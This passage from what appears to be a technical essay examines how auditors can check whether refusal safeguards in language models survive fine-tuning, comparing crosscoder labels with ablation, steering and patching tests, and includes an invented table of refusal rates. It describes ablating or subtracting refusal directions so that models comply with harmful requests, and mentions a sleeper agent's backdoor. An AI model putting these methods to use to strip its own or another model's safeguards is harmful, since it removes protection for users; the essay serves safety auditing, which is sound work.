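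A shift of one or two layers may mean little. The selection used only 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, and if two candidates were almost equally good, a tiny change in the model could change which one was selected. The shift from layer 31 to layer 21 in the medical Gemma is harder to explain this way. Even there, the selected layer is only where one direction worked best, and other layers may also carry the signal.

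### What a middle-layer crosscoder would probably report

These predictions assume that the crosscoder has latents for the refusal directions and that shrinkage is negligible.

| Change in the fine-tuned model | Likely label | Other signs in the crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Only later layers change | Shared, score near 0.5 | None |
| The refusal signal keeps its direction but drops to 68% of its strength | None, score 0.34 | Latent Scaling ratio near 0.68 |
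| The refusal direction turns by 46 degrees at the same strength | Shared, score 0.5 | Cosine similarity of 0.69 |
| The set of active features changes, but activations stay similar | Mostly shared | Differences in the models' activations on particular prompts |
| Refusal moves to another layer or token | Depends on the layer and text | Different results at other layers |

In the first case, the auditor would get a false shared label that examining the crosscoder more closely couldn't correct. The decoder lengths, the cosine similarity and the Latent Scaling ratios all describe activations at the layer the crosscoder reads, and those activations haven't changed. In a real model, the vectors would probably differ a little, because Guo and colleagues trained all the weights and Llama's general ability fell noticeably. But if the output-routing account is right, those differences wouldn't explain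 why the model stopped refusing.

With the drift that Asif and Amiri measured, the result depends on whether the signal weakened or changed direction, and it could vary between latents. A rough calculation from the overall loss of strength and the changed shares puts the first of the four cone directions at about 107% of its original strength and the others at 56%, 43% and 34%. If each direction had its own latent, the first latent would be labeled shared and the other three would get no label, so an auditor who checked only the strongest refusal latent would see no loss of strength.

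The evidence for changing features comes from *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the autoencoder study of Gemma 3 1B described earlier. In its safety run, the two models' activations at layer 13 of 26 had a cosine similarity of 0.996, but their latent activations had a similarity of 0.883. At layer 22, the similarities were 0.980 and 0.707. A crosscoder could hide some of this difference because it gives both models the same latent activation.

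The run trained the model to refuse, so it doesn't show a safeguard being lost. Most of the changes were also unrelated to safety. The study identified 30 features at layer 7 that switched on or off most often along unusual directions of change, and only two of them concerned safety. None of the ten identified at layer 22 did. The author infers from the higher count at layer 7 that safety training acts unusually early in the network. But the method took ten features for each unusual direction, so the counts only show that layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one.

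The label can also mislead if refusal moves to a different token. Suppose the original model has the refusal feature at strength 1 only on the last token of a request, and the fine-tuned model has it at strength 1 only on the fifth from last. One latent that fires with activation 1 on both tokens would get a decoder vector of length 0.5 in each model, because each model has the feature on half of those tokens. Its score would be 0.5, although the two models never represent refusal on the same token. Two exclusive latents would fit better, so this should happen only when the dictionary is too small or too few latents can be active.

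Even if another crosscoder is trained near the end of the network, its labels could easily miss late changes too. Both models begin helpful answers to ordinary questions with much the same words, so a late latent for compliance would probably be shared. After fine-tuning, it would also fire on harmful requests, but these would be too small a part of the training text to move its score out of the shared band.

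## Causal checks on a latent's function in each model

A crosscoder that reads a middle layer can't detect a change in how later layers use a feature. To find such a change, researchers have to alter the feature while the model is running and measure the effect on the output. They have done this mostly for latents that look exclusive to one model. For a shared safety latent, an auditor would have to run this test in both models and compare the results.

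### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour by removing that feature from the activations. If a model normally refuses 90% of harmful requests but only 30% once a latent is ablated, two-thirds of its refusals depended on that latent. Seth and colleagues demonstrate the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model. It refused all four harmful requests they tested, but none after they removed its refusal direction. With so few prompts and no random direction for comparison, this is more an illustration of the method than a measurement.

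Steering tests whether adding a feature's vector to the activations is enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that the model ever produces the behaviour this way on its own. In one *Delta-Crosscoder* experiment, for example, the fine-tuned model had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but endorsed it when the researchers added the vector of a latent they had found by comparing the two models.

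Adding a refusal vector could make a medical fine-tune refuse even if the model no longer produces that vector when it reads a harmful request. If steering works in both models, their later layers still respond to the feature, but the safeguard may have failed.

Activation patching can test whether activations are sufficient for refusal by copying them from a model that refuses into one that doesn't. Copying them the other way can test whether the original activations are necessary. The copied values come from a real run, so they are usually more natural than activations altered by adding a vector. But a patch replaces everything at its location, which can make the result hard to interpret. The final-layer patch described earlier restored almost all of the lost refusal signal but didn't show where the damage began.

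All three methods give results only for the prompts and settings tested. A latent can be necessary for refusing bomb requests but irrelevant to refusing questions about lethal doses.

### Turning base activations into chat activations

Minder and colleagues used a form of patching to find out which latents account for the difference between Gemma's base and chat models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result:

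$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{hybrid}} = \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$$

If the latents in $S$ contain what chat training changed, this hybrid should predict nearly the same next tokens as the real chat model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. If the hybrid gives token $v$ probability $p(v)$ and the chat model gives it $q(v)$, the divergence is

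$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. Suppose the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the hybrid gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.51. If adding some latents moves the hybrid to 0.8 for "Sorry" and 0.2 for "Sure", the divergence falls to 0.04, a reduction of 91%.

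The main test used 512 conversations in which the chat model answered user requests from a public dataset. Minder and colleagues averaged the divergence over full responses and, separately, over the second to tenth tokens of each response. The average was more than three times as high on those early tokens, which set the direction of an answer.

Replacing all latents' contributions with their chat versions, while keeping the base model's reconstruction error, reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and 78% on the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they seem to contain similar amounts of information about the difference between the base and chat models, but they differ in whether the relative decoder norm can be used to locate it.

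To test this, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms from the BatchTopK crosscoder. They split each group into a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-ranked half reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50%, and the lower-ranked half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did about as well as the lower-ranked half, or worse.

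Ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead of by the norm identified a useful half, which nearly matched the BatchTopK result on the early tokens. The L1 dictionary therefore contained latents that mattered for chat behaviour, but ranking by the norm didn't separate them from the artifacts. A repeat on 700,000 tokens from a different set of conversations gave similar results for the L1 crosscoder.

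The dictionary doesn't capture all of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues also did the reverse replacement, combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's error. Over full responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than replacing the latents did, for both crosscoders. On the early tokens, it did more than twice as badly. The dictionary therefore represents well how the chat model begins an answer, but over a whole response the error contains at least as much of the difference as the dictionary does.

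The two reductions over full responses add up to more than 100%. This is possible because, for small changes in activations, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Supplying half of what is missing can therefore remove about three-quarters of the divergence.

### Why this doesn't validate shared labels

The ranking experiment supports using the norm to find chat-specific latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder. Only 134 of that crosscoder's latents are labelled chat-only, so at least 1,454 of the 1,588 latents in the higher half are not. The result therefore supports the ranking more directly than it supports the cut-off of 0.9.

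It says very little about shared latents. When Minder and colleagues replaced all the latents, each one changed the base activation by

$$f_j(x)\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

If a shared latent has the same decoder vector in both models, this is zero. The experiment would then give the same result whether the latent is essential for refusal or has no effect. Shared latents with different vectors may have contributed to the 59% reduction, but the published results don't separate their contribution from that of the other latents.

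The experiment also uses only the chat model's later layers, so it can't show whether both models use a feature in the same way. The KL divergence covers every kind of difference in wording, so a latent that makes answers more polite could reduce it as much as one that makes the model refuse. The experiment used mostly ordinary instructional conversations, and the measurement omits the first token of each answer, where many refusals begin.

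### Steering across architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken used steering to check features from their comparisons of models with different architectures. At every token, they added the feature's decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$ to the activation $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, s_{\max}\, \mathbf{d}$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in the training data, so a strength of $\alpha = 1$ adds the feature at that level.

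Two exclusive features were steered on 30 prompts each, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. Steering the feature for American exceptionalism made Llama's answers increasingly nationalistic, while Qwen's stayed at the lowest rating. Steering the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party raised or lowered that alignment in Qwen's answers, depending on the sign of the steering, and had almost no effect on Llama's. On prompts about other countries, steering still produced content about America or the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests that the features don't represent national pride or propaganda in general.

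Other features had clear descriptions but no consistent steering effect, including one related to Falun Gong in Qwen and one related to Native American conflicts in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that some of these features only correlate with a behaviour or represent a small part of it. The same could be true of a shared latent that fires on harmful requests, and its survival would then matter little for refusal.

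They also steered shared features to compute the score described earlier, which compares a feature's effects in two models. They used three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and eleven steering strengths. But they steered the second model with a translated vector instead of the latent's own decoder vector for that model, so the score doesn't test whether the crosscoder paired two vectors with the same function. They also excluded features without a clear steering effect in the first model.

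The steering experiment in *Delta-Crosscoder* is closer to an audit of refusal than the other interventions discussed here. It steered a refusal latent in an original chat model and in a version fine-tuned on harmful advice. Adding the latent's vector made both models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. This is good evidence that the later layers of both models could still use a refusal signal. But the latent came from the part of the dictionary reserved for differences between the models, and subtracting a fixed vector doesn't show how much each model normally relies on the latent.

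None of the studies discussed here both ablates and steers a single shared refusal latent in two models, using each model's own decoder vector.

### A test for one shared refusal latent

An auditor could run such a test on the original chat model and its medical fine-tune as follows:

1. Collect 200 harmful prompts, 200 borderline ones (such as questions about lethal doses phrased as a doctor might phrase them) and 200 harmless ones.
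2. Measure how often each model refuses without any intervention.
3. Ablate the latent in each model along that model's own decoder vector, and measure refusals again.
4. Steer each model with its own vector at several strengths.
5. Repeat the interventions with randomly chosen latents.

Ablating a latent by subtracting $f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^m$ from the activation of model $m$ is risky here because $f_j(x)$ combines evidence from both models. Suppose only the original model represents a question as being about lethal doses, and this alone makes the latent activate at 1.5. The fine-tuned model's activation has no component along the latent's vector, so subtracting 1.5 times the vector leaves it with −1.5 along that direction. Later layers might process this as they would evidence that the request is harmless. If so, refusals would fall, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuned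 model had been relying on the feature.

It is safer to set the component along the vector to its usual value on harmless text. If $\mathbf{u}_m$ is the decoder vector scaled to length 1 and $c_m$ is the average of $\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{u}_m$ on harmless prompts, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \left(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{u}_m - c_m\right)\mathbf{u}_m$$

This changes almost nothing if the fine-tuned model no longer has the feature on a prompt, which is the correct result for the test. It also doesn't require running the other model on the same text.

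For steering, strength 1 should be the average amount by which harmful prompts raise this component in the original model. The auditor should use the same amount in the fine-tuned model, adjusted for any overall difference in activation size. If the auditor instead measured the amount in the fine-tuned model and the feature had disappeared, the value would be near zero and steering would have almost no effect.

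Random latents should have firing rates similar to the refusal latent's and produce changes of similar size. Otherwise, the refusal latent might seem special only because the intervention on it was larger. To save computation, the auditor can choose 20 such latents and use one on each prompt.

Suppose the latent has a relative decoder norm of 0.5 and the two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The test might give the following refusal rates, all of them invented:

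| Prompts | Model | No intervention | Latent ablated | Random latent ablated | Latent added at strength 1 | Random latent added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Original | 90% | 30% | 88% | 97% | 90% |
| Harmful | Fine-tuned | 75% | 70% | 73% | 93% | 76% |
| Borderline | Original | 50% | 15% | 49% | 85% | 51% |
| Borderline | Fine-tuned | 20% | 18% | 19% | 70% | 21% |
| Harmless | Original | 2% | 1% | 2% | 60% | 3% |
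| Harmless | Fine-tuned | 2% | 2% | 2% | 50% | 3% |

On harmful prompts, ablating the latent lowers the refusal rate by 60 percentage points in the original model and by 5 in the fine-tuned one. Random ablation lowers it by 2 points in each, so the latent's own effect is about 58 points before fine-tuning and 3 after. With 200 prompts, the sampling error on each drop is roughly 8 or 9 points, so the effect in the fine-tuned model might be zero, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to chance.

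The fine-tuned model still refuses 75% of harmful requests, but most of those refusals no longer depend on the feature, so the shared label would be misleading here. Steering still works in the fine-tuned model, so its later layers respond to the vector. Either the model no longer produces the feature on these prompts, or it does but its refusals no longer depend on it. Comparing the component's strength in the two models on the same prompts would distinguish these explanations.

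A model's refusal rate before ablation limits how far ablation can lower it. If the fine-tuned model had refused only 5% of harmful requests before ablation, the rate couldn't have fallen by more than 5 points. Before comparing the models, the auditor should also calculate the share of refusals that ablation removes. In the invented example, ablation removes two-thirds of refusals in the original model and one-fifteenth in the fine-tuned one.

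Assuming that both interventions work in the original model, the main possible results for the fine-tuned model are:

| Ablation lowers refusal | Steering raises refusal | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The latent still contributes to refusal on these prompts. |
| No | Yes | Later layers respond to the latent, but the model's refusals don't depend on it. |
| No | No | Later layers probably no longer use the latent for refusal. |
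| Yes | No | The latent is necessary but needs other features, or the steering strength is wrong. |

Another useful check is to steer the fine-tuned model with the original model's vector. In the medical Llama described earlier, strengthening the original refusal direction protected against attacks much better than strengthening the fine-tuned model's own. If the original vector works better here too, the later layers may still be adapted to the original direction.

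### Objections to the test

A model may have several features that can each cause a refusal. In the earlier readout example, if two features each contribute 4, removing one leaves a reading of 4. This is above the threshold of 3, so the model still refuses. Similarly, zeroing a single feature did not remove the sleeper agent's trained behaviour.

Backup features, which can take over when a latent is ablated, are a bigger problem for conclusions drawn from one model than for comparisons between two. If the original model had the same backups, ablation would have little effect there too. But fine-tuning might have added a backup, in which case ablation could have a smaller effect in the fine-tuned model even if the safeguard were no weaker. The auditor can check for backups by ablating related latents in larger and larger groups, and should treat a smaller effect as a sign that the mechanism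 changed, not as proof that the safeguard weakened.

Interventions can also put a model in a state it would never reach on its own. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the copyright-refusal feature, the model's answers also became much less coherent, and it mostly invented the copyrighted text. Someone who counted only refusals would have missed this. Using values from real harmless prompts and scoring coherence separately both reduce the problem. Random interventions of the same size help show how much damage comes from disturbing the model at all.

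The result of steering may depend heavily on its strength. One Llama feature for floating islands had no visible effect at a strength of 3. At 5, the model described itself as a floating island resort, and at 7 it produced repetitive nonsense. Two models may also reach the same effect at different strengths, so it is better to compare them across a range of strengths, up to the point where answers become incoherent.

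The choice of layer also matters. In the credit-risk model that Seth and colleagues tried to repair, safety-related features seemed concentrated in late layers, but steering those layers aggressively made the model much less useful. Gentler steering in early layers raised fair-lending refusals from 4.2% to 8.3% without lowering the quality score, although this was probably an increase from one refusal to two.

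A causal test can miss a latent's function because no set of prompts covers everything a model might be asked. *Delta-Crosscoder* includes a model that acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Steering the relevant latent had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, but when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for its favourite animal, subtracting the latent's vector made it say that it had none. A refusal latent could easily seem unimportant if the test lacks requests where it matters, so the auditor should include the kinds of request that the fine-tuning data makes most likely.

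The intervention should also cover the whole conversation, including the markers between turns. About 40% of the chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on those markers. Minder and colleagues built a hybrid that used the chat model's activations at the markers and base activations everywhere else. It came at least as close to the chat model as a hybrid built with the most chat-specific half of the latents. An auditor who ablated a latent only while the model was writing its answer might miss most of the latent's effect.

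Part of the safeguard may be in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, where no latent represents it. The auditor can estimate how much is missing by ablating the refusal direction itself, which doesn't require a dictionary. If this lowers refusal by 85 points and ablating every known refusal latent lowers it by 60, the latents leave a substantial part of the effect unexplained. The comparison is only approximate, because the direction may also contain things unrelated to refusal.

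### Compared with testing refusal directly

Giving both models the same prompts and counting refusals is much simpler than the causal test. With 600 prompts, it takes 1,200 answers. If the auditor uses three steering strengths, the causal test needs nine answers per prompt from each model: one without an intervention, four with the refusal latent altered and four with a random latent altered. The total is 10,800 answers, and a person or an automated grader has to judge each one.

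The auditor also needs a crosscoder. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used three H100 GPUs for about a day to collect activations and one H100 for about a day to train each crosscoder. The first crosscoder for a pair therefore took roughly 96 GPU-hours. Describing the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment. An auditor interested only in refusal could skip most of the descriptions, and could reuse the same crosscoder to test other latents.

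Direct testing measures what the company cares about, including failures caused by later layers or by features that no dictionary contains. But the results depend on the prompts. Seth and colleagues found that one medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, but only 22.1% of those in another, AdvBench. They combine seven such tests and separately count refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

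A causal test can show whether the same mechanism still produces the refusals. This might help predict how the model will behave on untested requests, since a new mechanism could fail on different ones, but nobody seems to have shown that the test helps with this. The test is more clearly useful after the refusal rate has fallen, because it can help show whether the signal is missing or later layers no longer respond to it, and these problems need different repairs.

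An auditor with limited time should therefore start by testing refusals directly, using both general prompts and prompts from the fine-tuning domain. If refusals have fallen, the safeguard has weakened, whatever the causal test finds. If they haven't, the causal test is worth the extra effort mainly when the company wants to claim that the original safety feature is still responsible for them.
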